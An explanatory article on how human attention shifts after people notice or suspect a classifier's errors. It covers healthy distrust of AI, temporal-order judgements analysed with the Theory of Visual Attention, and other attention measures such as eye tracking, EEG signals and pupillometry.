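# How human attention shifts after observing errors made by an automated classifier

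## What does it mean for attention to shift after a machine's error?

Attention shifts after a classifier error when a person who has seen or begun to suspect a wrong label changes what they select for closer processing. The subject lies between the psychology of visual attention and the study of how people work with AI systems, and few researchers have studied it directly. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments with students, which provide most of the direct evidence. Claims that go beyond these experiments are inferred from related fields, such as research on people's own mistakes and on the supervision of automated equipment.

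Peters and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a clinician looking at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that an AI system has labelled "cancerous". The breast tissue is dense, and the clinician knows that mammography works poorly on dense tissue, so they doubt the label. The clinician may then give this image more attention than one whose label they have no such reason to doubt. The example is only an illustration, as the experiments used simple coloured shapes.

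### Errors, and people who can see them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels to train and test a simple classifier. Half the reviews were genuine, and paid online workers had made up the other half. The program learned a weight for each word from 80% of the reviews, then labelled the remaining 320 as genuine or deceptive. It labelled 87% of them correctly and misclassified about forty, meaning that it gave them a label that did not match their true category.

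A person can react to a misclassification only after noticing or at least suspecting it. In Lai and Tan's study, people working without the machine's help correctly told genuine reviews from fake ones 51.1% of the time, about the same as chance. There is little reason to expect a wrong label to shift such a reader's attention, because it looks the same to them as a right one.

The clinician is better placed, having some knowledge to compare with the label. This knowledge need not be about the subject matter. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a computer scientist with no medical training who doubts a medical AI's result because of artefacts in the image. In both cases, the knowledge gives grounds for doubt but doesn't prove the label wrong. The dense breast may contain a tumour, in which case the clinician is doubting a correct label. Attention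 can therefore shift after a correct label and stay the same after an error. Experimenters avoid this problem by teaching people the categories first and by writing the labels themselves, so that they know which ones are wrong. A set of labels like this, which participants take or imagine to be an AI's output, is a mock-up classifier.

### Attention as selection

The eyes take in far more than the mind can process, so the mind has to select some inputs over others. This selection is called visual attention. According to *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026), it determines which inputs people become aware of, store in memory and act on. People can completely miss what they don't select, even when it is conspicuous.

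Attention usually moves with the eyes. Vision is sharpest at the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and people move their eyes roughly three times a second to point it at what they want to examine. This is overt attention, and an eye tracker can record it. Covert attention means selecting something without moving the eyes to it. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* traces its systematic study to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who sat in a dark room with his eyes on a single pinhole of light and found that he could still select a region elsewhere. A clinician with two mammograms side by side could look at one while attending partly to the other, and an eye tracker would not register the attention to the second. Researchers have to infer covert attention from how people perform on tasks such as judging which of two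 events came first.

"Paying more attention" can mean two things, and the experiments depend on keeping them apart. One is how much a person can process in a given time, and the other is how that total is shared out. Peters and colleagues work with a model, the Theory of Visual Attention, that gives each a number. Attentional capacity, C, is the total processing speed in items per second, or hertz (Hz). Attentional weight, w, is the share of it that one item receives. With two images on a screen:

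speed for image 1 = C × w

speed for image 2 = C × (1 − w)

Suppose C is 90 Hz and w is 0.6. The first image gets 54 Hz and the second gets 36 Hz. If w falls to 0.5, each gets 45 Hz, so attention has moved from the first image to the second while the total has stayed the same. If instead w stays at 0.5 while C drops from 90 to 80 Hz, each image goes from 45 to 40 Hz. The person is processing less, but attention has not moved between the images.

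A wrong label could in principle affect either the weight w or the capacity C. Before running their experiments, Peters and colleagues expected a wrongly labelled image to gain weight relative to a correctly labelled one. They thought capacity could change in either direction. Doubt might make people more alert and raise C, or the mismatch between image and label might take effort and lower it. A change in C is therefore harder to interpret than a change in w.

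### Where attention could go

In the mammogram example, attention goes to the image that is, or seems to be, mislabelled itself. The clinician takes in more of this image than of the one beside it, and the effect could end before the next pair appears.

Attention could also shift to later items of the same kind as the mislabelled ones. After catching a few wrong labels on dense breasts, the clinician would look harder at the next dense breast, even if its label is correct. To do this, the clinician has to learn what the mislabelled images have in common. Designers would probably like to see this shift most. Peters and colleagues quote earlier work in which the ideal user correctly understands a model's "error boundaries", meaning where it tends to go wrong. They propose an experiment in which a mock-up classifier errs on only one subtype of image, but in their published study the errors fell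 on all types.

Or the clinician could watch the machine more closely on images of every tissue type, and perhaps check its other outputs too. Effort then shifts from other work to checking the machine, and need not favor one kind of image over another.

Each of these shifts needs its own evidence. If an experiment shows two images at once and finds that people give extra weight to the mislabelled one, it does not establish what happens when the next two appear. A clinician who learns to scrutinise images of dense breasts may spend less time on other images, so that the total amount of checking stays the same. An error that is obvious at a glance might draw no extra attention to the image but still leave the clinician wary of the system for the rest of the day, and measuring attention to that image alone would not detect this.

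Images of dense breasts are hard to read and might attract attention for that reason alone. Extra attention to later images of this kind counts as a shift only if it exceeds what similar images received before the errors, or what they receive from people who saw no errors.

### Trust, distrust and reliance

Researchers have mostly studied reactions to AI errors in terms of trust. The field's most common definition of trust comes from Lee and See's work on automation. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) adopts it, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) stresses that people often trust systems that lack it. Reliance is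 the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. Overreliance is acting on output that is wrong, and disuse is setting aside output that is right. Distrust, in a definition that Paaßen and colleagues take from organisational psychology, is a confident negative expectation about what another will do. It goes with scepticism, wariness and vigilance.

Distrust makes people more sensitive to false information, but it also pushes them to disbelieve what is true. Healthy distrust is a careful stance towards an AI, meant to prompt checking without wholesale rejection. The term is new, and its meaning has changed. Peters's conference poster *Assessing visual attention when distrusting AI decisions*, which announced plans for this kind of experiment, defined it as "a temporary state of increased attention and vigilance" towards a possibly inadequate decision. Paaßen and colleagues use the term more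 broadly, for a partly rational and partly emotional stance towards a whole practice of using AI. In one of their examples, a health insurer scores its customers' risk of future illness. Even if the scores satisfy every technical requirement, a customer who faces a higher premium still has grounds for distrust.

The poster's wording makes increased attention part of healthy distrust, so detecting it means detecting at least part of that distrust. Under the broader wording, attention is at most a symptom, and researchers would have to show that attention and distrust occur together. The 2026 experiments treated attention as a possible indicator whose usefulness was still to be tested, which seems safer.

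Researchers disagree about whether distrust is anything more than low trust. On the one-dimensional view, the two are opposite ends of a scale, and a clinician who double-checks every dense breast trusts the system less. *Between map and maze*, a review, records that some studies of healthcare AI use such a scale, with answers from complete distrust to complete trust. On the two-dimensional view, a person can have high trust and high distrust at once, relying on a system for most of its work while watching for its failures. Questionnaire data somewhat favor this second view. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on the field's most widely used trust scale. Its makers had treated the scale as measuring one thing, but two factors fitted the answers better than one. However, the distrust items on that scale are also the negatively worded ones, which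 careless respondents tend to misread. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, cite a finding that careless answers from 10% of respondents can be enough to distort a questionnaire's factor structure. They also relay the complaint of Schoorman and colleagues that researchers who claimed to measure distrust had merely reversed the wording of trust questions. A compromise keeps the single scale but puts a zone of suspicion in the middle, where people look for more information before committing to trust or distrust. Peters (2025), in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers two dimensions but concedes that the matter is not fully resolved.

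### What ratings and decisions leave out

Researchers cannot tell from a trust rating or a record of reliance whether a person noticed an error. Someone who follows wrong advice may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed something wrong and deferred to the machine anyway. A person who rejects the advice may have spotted the error, or may reject much of the machine's advice out of habit.

Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews shows the problem in real data, though it measured decisions and not attention. Some participants saw the classifier's label with a heatmap, in which darker shading marked the words that most influenced the classifier. Others saw the label with words highlighted at random. Lai and Tan used "trust" to mean the share of labels that participants followed, which is a measure of reliance. Random highlighting gave no reason to believe a label, but it still raised this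 share significantly, to 73.4%, compared with 78.7% for the real heatmaps. Telling participants that the machine was right only 50% of the time also raised the share, compared with telling them nothing about accuracy. In all five set-ups compared in this part of the study, participants followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

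Lai and Tan left open why participants followed wrong labels. Peters and colleagues use the case to point out that participants may not have noticed the errors, or may have noticed them and followed the labels anyway. It seems more likely that most of them didn't notice, since unaided readers barely beat chance. But that is a guess based on the difficulty of the task, and the reliance figures are not enough to confirm it.

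Trust ratings have the same limitation. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) point out that people may report high trust either because they cannot judge what the system is capable of or because they have judged it accurately and found it good. The amount of trust does not distinguish the two. Ratings also vary with personality, prior knowledge and circumstances. An experimenter could ask after every label whether it was correct. This would pick up the errors people are sure about, but it would be worse at picking up a vague sense that something is wrong, which people may be unable to put into words. Peters and colleagues count this sense among the things a good user should have. Being asked also prompts people to check, so it may produce the vigilance the experimenter is trying to detect.

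Attention is worth measuring because it operates before a person has settled on a decision, and doubt might affect it even in someone who cannot report that doubt and goes on to accept the label. If mislabelled images reliably drew more attention than comparable images with correct labels, that would suggest that people had registered something about the errors, whatever they then decided. Finding no shift would be much weaker evidence that they had registered nothing, because a person can notice an error without giving the image extra attention. Attention may also respond to things unrelated to the label, such as how strongly an image stands out from its background.

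Peters himself has doubts about the method. Researchers established it using manipulations that directly change a stimulus's appearance, such as how conspicuous it is. Mislabelling an image does not change the image. The error lies in how the label relates to a combination of the image's features, and a technique developed for simpler differences may not detect it.

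## How can judging which came first show where attention is?

In a temporal-order judgement (TOJ), two events happen in quick succession and a person says which came first. When the gap is only a few hundredths of a second, people often get the order wrong, and they tend to do so by saying that the event they were attending to came first. With enough of these answers, researchers can estimate how a person divided attention between two images. None of the experiments that established the method involved a classifier, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people react to wrong labels.

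### The task

On each trial, the participant looks at a mark in the middle of a screen with an image on either side. Each image briefly disappears and comes back, one starting slightly before the other. The participant presses a key to say whether the left or right image flickered first, with no time limit. There is no key for "at the same time", so participants who cannot tell have to guess.

Researchers call one image the probe and the other the reference. The probe is the image whose effect on attention is being tested, for instance a mislabelled image beside a correctly labelled one. It appears equally often on each side, so that a habit of pressing the left key does not favour it. The time between the two flickers is the stimulus-onset asynchrony, or SOA, which is negative when the probe comes first. A common set of SOAs is 0 milliseconds (ms) plus 16.7, 50 and 100 ms in each direction.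 On a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, one frame lasts 16.7 ms. The computer presents the SOAs in random order and repeats each one dozens of times.

The researcher then plots the percentage of "probe first" answers against the SOA. The percentage falls along an S-shaped curve, from nearly 100% when the probe leads by 100 ms to almost zero when it trails by 100 ms. Researchers usually describe this curve with two numbers. The point of subjective simultaneity, or PSS, is the SOA at which people give each answer half the time. The slope indicates how well people can tell the order, and is commonly measured by the difference limen, which is roughly the change in SOA needed to move the answers from 50% to 75%. A steep curve means a small difference limen and accurate judgements.

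If a participant treats both images alike, the PSS should be close to zero. If they pay more attention to the probe, they will often say it flickered first even when the reference flickered slightly earlier. The reference then has to flicker slightly earlier for them to choose each image 50% of the time, so the PSS becomes positive.

### Prior entry

To time a star, astronomers watched it cross a wire in the telescope while listening to the beats of a clock, and different observers recorded different times. Kelber and Ulrich (2024), in *Independent-channels models of temporal-order judgment revisited*, note that astronomers knew of these discrepancies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Titchener proposed a general rule, which he called the law of prior entry, that people perceive an event they are attending to earlier than one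 they are not.

Modern tests usually direct attention with a cue. Ono's *The Perception of Temporal Order can be Influenced by Retrospective Stimulation* describes a 1993 experiment in which Hikosaka and colleagues flashed a small dot near one of two targets, 150 ms before the targets appeared. Participants judged the target near the dot to have appeared 30 to 70 ms earlier than it did. Ono found the same kind of effect with 14 participants when the cue came 17 to 100 ms before the targets.

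Judgements of which came first also depend on who is making them. *Time Order as Psychological Bias* reports repeated tests of the same people, who differed in the order they perceived, and these differences persisted over time. Directing attention shifted people's judgements, but not enough to cancel these differences. A PSS of 10 ms may therefore be a person's habit, so a researcher has to compare it with the same person's PSS in a neutral condition before attributing it to attention.

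### What a shifted PSS leaves open

Suppose the PSS moves by 10 ms in favour of a mislabelled image. The participant may have processed that image faster than usual, or processed the correctly labelled image more slowly. The difference matters to anyone designing a checking task, because the second case would mean that a mislabelled image can slow the processing of a correctly labelled one. Attention may also have played no part. When the order was unclear, the participant may have pressed the key for the mislabelled image simply because it was on their mind.

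Tünnermann and Scharlau (2016), in *Peripheral Visual Cues*, found that people sometimes confuse a cue with the target beside it. Because the cue appears first, the target then seems to appear earlier than it did. These confusions contributed to the shift in the curve, though the cue also changed how fast people processed the targets. A mislabelled image can itself flicker, which avoids this confusion because there is no separate cue beside it.

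Ono's main finding is harder to explain if a shift in the PSS simply reflects where attention was. When the cue appeared 50 ms after both targets, the target on its side seemed later. With 16 participants, the PSS differed by about 74 ms between right and left cues. A cue that comes after the targets cannot have given one of them a head start. Ono suggests that people see a kind of motion from the target towards the cue, and that this motion affects the order they perceive. If so, events after the targets can shift the PSS as much as attention beforehand can.

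Researchers can guard against a preference for one item by asking participants in one session which item came first and in another which came second. Someone who just likes to pick the cued item will pick it both times, so it counts as first in one session and second in the other, and the preference cancels out when the researcher combines the sessions. Ono did this, and the 74 ms remained. However, this method does not correct for participants who, when in doubt, decide that the cued item came later and answer either question accordingly.

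Ono concedes that this may have happened, and a further experiment gives some reason to suspect it did. Fifteen participants saw the same displays but only had to say whether the two targets had appeared at the same time, so there was no item to prefer. The PSS still differed between left and right cues, but only by about 7 ms. Perhaps most of the original 74 ms difference came from how people decide when they are unsure. Ono also considers another explanation, that judging order involves more perceptual processes than judging simultaneity does. The gap between the two tasks may therefore reflect more than bias.

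Another precaution is to ask participants about something unrelated to the cue. Tünnermann and Scharlau (2018), in *Stuck on a Plateau?*, marked a place on the screen but had participants type the two letters in the order they saw them. Participants could favour the marked place only by tracking which letter stood there, which makes a bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. In a study of mislabelled images, answering "left" or "right" gives weaker protection, because participants who have noticed the error know which side it is on.

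### A race between two images

The psychologist Claus Bundesen's Theory of Visual Attention (TVA) gives researchers more information than a PSS and a slope do. It describes perception as a race between the two images to enter visual short-term memory, which holds three or four items. The person perceives whichever image enters first as having appeared first. The probe races at a rate of v_p = C × w and the reference at v_r = C × (1 − w), where C is again the total capacity and w is the probe's share of it.

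The outcome is partly a matter of chance. As long as an image has not yet entered memory, its chance of doing so in the next instant stays the same. For an image with rate v, this leads to

chance of having entered by time t = 1 − exp(−v × t)

where exp(−x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. It starts at 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows.

When the probe flickers first, by a lead of s, it has a 1 − exp(−v_p × s) chance of entering memory before the reference flickers. Otherwise, with a chance of exp(−v_p × s), neither image has entered memory when the reference flickers. The probe's lead then no longer helps it, because its chance of entering in the next instant is the same as it was at the start.

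From here on, the probe wins with a chance of v_p / (v_p + v_r). To win at a given moment, it has to enter at that moment while the reference is still outside. The chance of this is proportional to v_p × exp(−v_p × t) × exp(−v_r × t), and adding it up over all moments gives v_p / (v_p + v_r). The capacity C cancels out of this fraction and leaves w. Adding both ways of winning gives the formula for trials on which the probe leads:

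chance of "probe first" = 1 − exp(−v_p × s) + w × exp(−v_p × s) = 1 − (1 − w) × exp(−v_p × s)

When the reference leads by s, the probe can win in only one way. The reference must fail to enter memory during its lead, and the probe must then win the rest of the race:

chance of "probe first" = w × exp(−v_r × s)

For example, if C is 100 Hz and w is 0.6, the probe's rate is 60 Hz and the reference's is 40 Hz. When the probe leads by 20 ms (0.02 seconds), the chance of "probe first" is 1 − 0.4 × exp(−1.2), or about 88%. When the probe trails by 20 ms, the chance is 0.6 × exp(−0.8), or about 27%. The table compares these values with those for an even split of the same capacity.

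| Timing of the probe's flicker | "Probe first" if w = 0.6 | "Probe first" if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms before the reference | 98% | 96% |
| 20 ms before | 88% | 82% |
| at the same time | 60% | 50% |
| 20 ms after | 27% | 18% |
| 50 ms after | 8% | 4% |

When both images flicker at the same time, the percentage of "probe first" answers equals w, regardless of capacity. Attention affects the answers most at short intervals between flickers and has almost no effect at long ones, where almost everyone gets the order right.

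The PSS follows from the same formula. When w is above 0.5, the answers reach 50% where w × exp(−v_r × s) = 0.5, so

PSS = ln(2w) / v_r

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example this is ln(1.2) / 40, or about 4.6 ms. With an even split it is zero. No one would notice a lead of 4.6 ms, but *The time course of salience* gives a reason to care about such small advantages. Items compete for limited resources, so a slight edge can determine whether a person becomes aware of an item at all.

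The PSS depends on the capacity C as well as on w. If C in the example were 50 Hz instead of 100 Hz, the PSS would double to about 9.1 ms, even though the probe would still have 60% of the attention. Someone who looked only at the PSS would conclude that attention had shifted further.

The model helps show whether one image gained speed or the other lost it. Suppose both images start at 50 Hz. Raising the probe to 60 Hz and lowering the reference to about 43 Hz would each produce a PSS of about 1.7 ms, but the curve would be steeper with the faster probe. People would judge the probe to be first on 86% of trials when it leads by 20 ms and on 20% when it trails by 20 ms, compared with 83% and 23% with the slower reference. With enough trials and a neutral condition for comparison, a researcher can tell the two cases apart.

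The basic model has no term for a preference for one answer, though. If participants pick the mislabelled image whenever they are unsure, "probe first" answers rise mainly at short intervals, much as they would with a higher w. The estimate of w then includes this preference, so the precautions described above are as necessary for w as for the PSS.

### Working backwards from the answers

The formulas predict answers from C and w, so researchers use Bayesian estimation to work backwards from the observed answers to C and w. A computer calculates how probable those answers would be under many combinations of C and w. It then combines these probabilities with a prior, which is a description of how plausible each value was before the experiment. Peters and colleagues, for instance, used a broad prior for C centred near 50 Hz and treated all values of w between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

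The result is a range of values with a probability attached to each. Researchers often summarise it with the 95% highest density interval (HDI), which contains the most probable values that together hold 95% of the total probability. If the HDI for w runs from 0.57 to 0.59, an even split is very unlikely, provided that the model is right, but if it runs from 0.45 to 0.65, both an even and an uneven split remain plausible.

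A hierarchical version of the model estimates the group and its members together. Suppose most participants have a C near 60 Hz, but one person's few, erratic answers suggest 150 Hz. The model moves that person's estimate towards the group, because chance is a more likely explanation than an extraordinary capacity. With more data from that person, it would move the estimate less. This makes estimates better on average, but a person who really is unusual will look more ordinary than they are. Peters and colleagues pooled C in this way and estimated each participant's w separately.

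### Tests with conspicuous and with meaningful items

If w measures attention, it should rise for items that are known to attract attention. Krüger, Tünnermann and Scharlau (2016) tested this in *Fast and Conspicuous?* with a 17-by-17 grid of bars. All the bars had the same orientation, except in one condition, where the probe was at a right angle to the rest. An item that stands out from its surroundings like this is called salient.

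The outcome depended heavily on the event that participants judged. When 20 people judged which of two bars appeared first, salience made next to no difference. In the next experiment another 20 judged which bar disappeared first, and w for the salient bar was 0.39, well below an even split. Krüger and colleagues suggest that attention may prolong the time for which people see a bar, so that it seems to vanish later. The gap it leaves may also attract attention. Only when the bars flickered, vanishing for 80 ms and then returning, did the expected result emerge. With 19 participants, w for the salient bar was 0.64. (These weights include a small correction, because the probe always came at a predictable moment, which gave it a slight advantage even when it was not salient.)

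In the flicker experiment, the model also estimated how fast participants processed each bar, which a PSS alone does not show. They processed the probe at 27.5 Hz when it was salient and 20.6 Hz when it was not. They processed the reference at 13.2 Hz beside a salient probe and 18.1 Hz beside a non-salient one. Total capacity was about the same in both conditions, so the salient probe gained speed at the expense of the reference, as expected from a shift of attention.

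A fourth experiment lessens the concern that Krüger and colleagues, who had tried two other events before the flicker, kept going until the method worked. It used the flicker again but made the probe stand out by its brightness. The 30 participants included the researchers. A black bar among white ones received a w of 0.58 and a dark grey bar received 0.54, so w rose with the strength of the salience as well as with its presence. The evidence supports w as a measure of attention to flickering items, but doesn't justify assuming the same for items that appear or disappear.

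A test that varies only meaning is more relevant here, because mislabelling an image does not make it more conspicuous. Banh, Tünnermann and colleagues (2024), in *Benefiting from binary negations?*, showed 42 online participants a red and a green bar among grey ones. Before the bars flickered, a voice said "now red" or "not green" to make red the target, or "now green" or "not red" to make green the target. Participants then said whether the target had flickered first or second. The "now" and "not" conditions used the same colours and differed only in wording.

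The target's w was 0.576 after instructions with "now" and 0.504, almost exactly an even split, after instructions with "not". The two HDIs did not overlap. Capacity (C) was 53.8 Hz after "now" and 44.5 Hz after "not". Banh and colleagues put the PSS at 6.1 ms after "now" and 0.4 ms after "not". The formula above gives 6.2 and 0.4 ms for these values of C and w, so the two descriptions of the data agree.

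These results suggest that what people understand about an item can change w even when its appearance stays the same. But participants answered directly about the target, and a tendency to answer "first" for whichever colour the voice had just named would produce part of the pattern without any shift of attention. An earlier run of the experiment also produced data partly at chance level, and Banh and colleagues repeated it because of concerns that people could not understand one of the voices. The effect of a wrong label on w could well be smaller, because it doesn't tell people which colour matters as an instruction does.

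In an experiment with 30 participants that measured only capacity, C was 36.1 Hz after "now" and 29.4 Hz after "not". It was lowest for the first "not" in a series, at 26.1 Hz, and rose to 30.9 Hz by the fifth. Banh and colleagues conclude that understanding a negation takes up resources that people would otherwise use for seeing. This makes it more plausible that a classifier error, where the label doesn't match the image, could lower C too.

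### How far to trust the numbers

In TVA, an item's weight is a sum over its features, such as being red or round. Each feature contributes the strength of the sensory evidence that the item has it, multiplied by the feature's pertinence, meaning its importance to the person at that moment. A bright image and an important one can therefore have the same w, so a higher w does not show why an item received more attention. Researchers who want to isolate importance have to keep the images themselves alike. This is feasible with labels, since the same image can carry a correct label on one trial and a wrong one on another.

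The smooth curve is a simplification. Some researchers had reported a plateau in the middle, a range of short intervals over which the answers hardly change, but with the usual amount of data this could have been chance. In *Stuck on a Plateau?*, Tünnermann and Scharlau collected about ten times as much data, with 240 repetitions at each of 21 SOAs spaced 10 ms apart. The four participants, who included both researchers, did show a plateau.

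Two models explain the plateau differently. In one, people need a minimum gap between the items to perceive any order, and they guess when the gap is shorter. In the other, a second item that follows within about 10 to 20 ms restarts the processing of both, so the earlier one loses its lead. The data did not clearly favour either model, and neither did well when a cue strongly directed attention to one item. The basic race formula has no plateau, and seven widely spaced SOAs are too few to reveal one.

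This matters most when C is high. If attention is evenly split and the reference leads by 50 ms, the formula predicts "probe first" on 18% of trials at a capacity of 40 Hz and 14% at 50 Hz. Between 100 and 110 Hz, the prediction only falls from 4% to 3%. Over 40 trials at this interval, the expected number of "probe first" answers changes by less than half an answer. Someone with a high capacity makes so few mistakes at longer intervals that the estimate depends mainly on the shortest ones, where the predictions for 100 and 110 Hz still differ by less than two percentage points. A plateau would also make the formula least accurate at these short intervals. Estimates of C therefore become less certain as C rises, and a difference of a few hertz should be interpreted more cautiously near 100 Hz than near 40 Hz.

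Typical values of C also vary between experiments. Krüger and colleagues found values of roughly 30 to 50 Hz in three of their experiments, while *Self-association enhances early attentional selection through automatic prioritization of socially salient signals* gives the usual average for similar stimuli as about 60 Hz. Peters and colleagues describe their estimates as comparatively high. Banh and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory comparison of a browser-based version with the standard laboratory version. People's performance on the two was correlated, but average C and w were lower in the browser. Biermeier, in *One Step Forward*, points out that users of TVA implicitly assume its parameters remain related across tasks if conditions are comparable. It is safer to compare values of C within one experiment than between experiments.

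Little of this evidence shows how stable C and w are within one person from day to day. *Time Order as Psychological Bias* describes lasting individual differences, but these are in perceived order, which depends on both C and w. Capacity can change within a session, as it did when people heard several negations in a row. A study that measures attention before an error on one day and after it on another would need a control group to separate the effect of the error from ordinary variation.

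Each estimate also draws on many trials. Biermeier, Banh and Scharlau note in *Challenges in the Online Estimation of Attentional Processing Speed* that processing speed cannot be observed directly, and that shifts of attention are too brief to collect much data while they last. Their simulations suggest that quick, repeated estimates are feasible if speed changes only a little from one moment to the next and the starting value is well known. Without such assumptions, the method yields an average over many trials of the same kind. This average can show that people give mislabelled images more weight over the course of an experiment, but it would not reveal a change that follows a single error and fades within seconds.

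## What do other measures of attention add?

A temporal-order judgement measures attention at the moment when the images flicker. In the practice trials of the experiment with labels, Peters and colleagues had the images flicker 1.7 to 1.9 seconds after they appeared. Covert attention can move between two places in a tenth of a second or less, so a participant's attention had time to move to the mislabelled image and back before the flicker. Other methods measure attention at other moments, and a few can be used while people do their normal jobs. The evidence on how well these methods perform comes from other areas of research, mostly studies of threatening pictures and emotional faces.

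### Where the eyes go

An eye tracker films the eyes and calculates where on the screen a person is looking. Researchers use this record to find which image the person looks at first (the first fixation), how long they look at each image (dwell time) and how often they go back to an image (the number of checks). They usually treat an early first fixation as a sign that an image attracted attention and a long dwell time as a sign that it held attention.

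Dwell time can mislead because people look longer at images that are hard to interpret, whether or not the classifier labeled them correctly. People can also look straight at an error without noticing it, and eye trackers can't detect covert attention, which shifts without eye movement.

### How fast people find or respond to something

In a spatial cueing task, an arrow or flash marks one place on the screen, and a target then appears there or somewhere else. People usually respond faster at the marked place, and the time saved is a measure of attention. The dot-probe task uses two pictures instead of a cue. In *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat*, Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues (2014) showed 96 students a threatening and a neutral picture side by side for 500 ms. Two dots then replaced one of the pictures, and participants pressed a key to indicate whether the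 dots were arranged horizontally or vertically. If attention was still on the threatening picture, they should have responded faster when the dots appeared there. In a study of AI errors, a mislabelled image would replace the threatening picture.

*The relationship between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias to thin bodies* points out that a fast answer could mean either that attention went to the picture quickly or that it was slow to leave.

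Visual search tasks measure how long people take to find a target among other items, and researchers often vary the number of items. If each extra item adds 30 ms, people probably have to work through the display, but if extra items add almost nothing, the target attracts attention by itself. To test whether a wrong label in a grid of images attracts attention unprompted, it would be better to have people search for something unrelated, such as a small letter that sometimes lies on the mislabelled image. Asking them to find the wrong label would make them look for errors. In both tasks, the search time includes the time taken to recognise the target and press a key.

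Letter-report tasks are the older way of estimating capacity (C) and attentional weight (w). Several letters appear for a fraction of a second before a pattern covers them, and participants report the letters they recognised. C determines how quickly the number of reported letters rises with exposure time, and w determines which letters people report. Participants don't judge which letter came first, so a habit of answering "first" for the mislabelled image cannot distort the result. But the experimenter has to place letters on or near the images, which may draw attention away from the images.

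### Signals from the brain

When a person attends to something on one side, electrodes at the back of the head record a slightly more negative voltage on the opposite side than on the same side. This difference is called the N2pc, and it usually appears 200 to 300 ms after a display or cue. Kappenman and colleagues recorded it in the same participants who did the dot-probe task. They found a clear N2pc of 0.66 microvolts towards the threatening picture between 175 and 225 ms after the pictures appeared.

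Threatening and neutral pictures also differ in brightness and detail, which can affect the N2pc. This is less of a problem with labels, since the image can stay the same. Tiny eye movements called microsaccades are harder to deal with. Liu, Kong and van Ede (2025), in *Microsaccades strongly modulate but do not directly cause the EEG N2pc marker*, had 23 people attend to one of two objects without looking at it. Their eyes moved slightly towards that object on 38% of trials, away from it on 24%, and in neither direction on 39%. The N2pc was strong with movements towards the object, weak without any movement and undetectable with movements away from it. Yet participants answered accurately on the trials with movements away, and another brain signal indicated that their attention had shifted. A missing N2pc therefore doesn't prove that attention stayed where it was.

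Researchers also disagree about whether the N2pc reflects a boost to the attended item or suppression of its neighbours. Li, Liu and Hu (2018) favour the first explanation in *Further Evidence That N2pc Reflects Target Enhancement Rather Than Distracter Suppression*.

The contralateral delay activity (CDA) is a similar difference between the two sides of the head, but it lasts as long as a person holds items from one side of the display in memory. *Neural correlates of a load-dependent decline in visual working memory* reports it from 300 to 900 ms and from 1,900 to 2,500 ms into the period of remembering. The CDA grows with the number of items, but *Is the Contralateral Delay Activity (CDA) a robust neural correlate* reanalysed data in which it was about the same for six items as for three. It also reflects only part of what memory does. In *Context Binding in Visual Working Memory Is Reflected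 in Bilateral Event-Related Potentials*, people's performance changed but the CDA did not when it was harder to remember which item went with which location or sequence position. The CDA might therefore show that someone remembers a mislabelled image without showing whether they remember its label.

In *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention*, Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) measured both signals while people monitored a simple algorithm presented as an AI. Their task is closer to observing classifier errors than viewing threatening pictures is, but they compared reliable systems with unreliable ones, not right suggestions with wrong ones.

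### The size of the pupil

Pupils shrink in bright light, and *Uncovering Distinct Drivers of Covert Attention in Complex Environments With Pupillometry* describes evidence that covert attention to a bright place also makes them shrink. *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* (Naber, Savva and colleagues, 2026) describes using this effect to follow attention across a screen. Participants kept their eyes on the centre while shifting attention from a cue to a target. One probe flashed on each trial, at a place and time that varied between trials, and stronger pupil constriction indicated more attention there. Attention left the cue after about 120 ms and reached the target after about 280 ms, though Naber and colleagues call these estimates rough. The estimates combine many trials, so the method does not show a shift on any single trial.

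Pupils also widen with mental effort, so a wider pupil after a wrong label could mean that the person is working harder. Pupil size does not show which image they are attending to, and a darker image or a change in the room's lighting could also widen the pupil.

### The time and path of an answer

Response time is the simplest measure, and in many jobs a computer could log it. If people take longer to judge wrong labels, they may be examining the image more closely, struggling to categorise it or hesitating over the answer, and response time alone does not show which.

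Mouse paths give some information about what happens before a person answers. *Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which people click a button at the bottom of the screen, read the word "whale" and move the mouse to "mammal" or "fish" in the top corners. If the path bends towards "fish" before ending at "mammal", the wrong answer probably competed with the right one. If people used the mouse to judge an image's label "correct" or "wrong", a bend towards "wrong" could be a sign that someone doubted the label before accepting it.

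However, such a bend reflects competition between answers, not attention to an image. Wulff and colleagues also report that decisions seem to influence the hand intermittently rather than continuously, so a straight path does not rule out doubt. The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* describes a comparison in which it varied substantially between four ways of starting a trial.

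### The measures side by side

| Measure | Covert or overt attention | When it samples attention | Separates capacity from its distribution? | Usable during real work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-order judgements with TVA | Mainly covert | At the flicker | Yes | No, needs added flickers |
| First fixation | Overt | At the first look | No | Yes |
| Dwell time and checks | Overt | Throughout viewing | No, shows only how looking is divided | Yes |
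| Spatial cueing and dot-probe | Mainly covert if the eyes stay still | When the target appears | No | No, needs added targets |
| Visual search time | Both | From display to answer | No | Only if the job is a search |
| Letter report with TVA | Covert | During a brief display | Yes | No, needs added letters |
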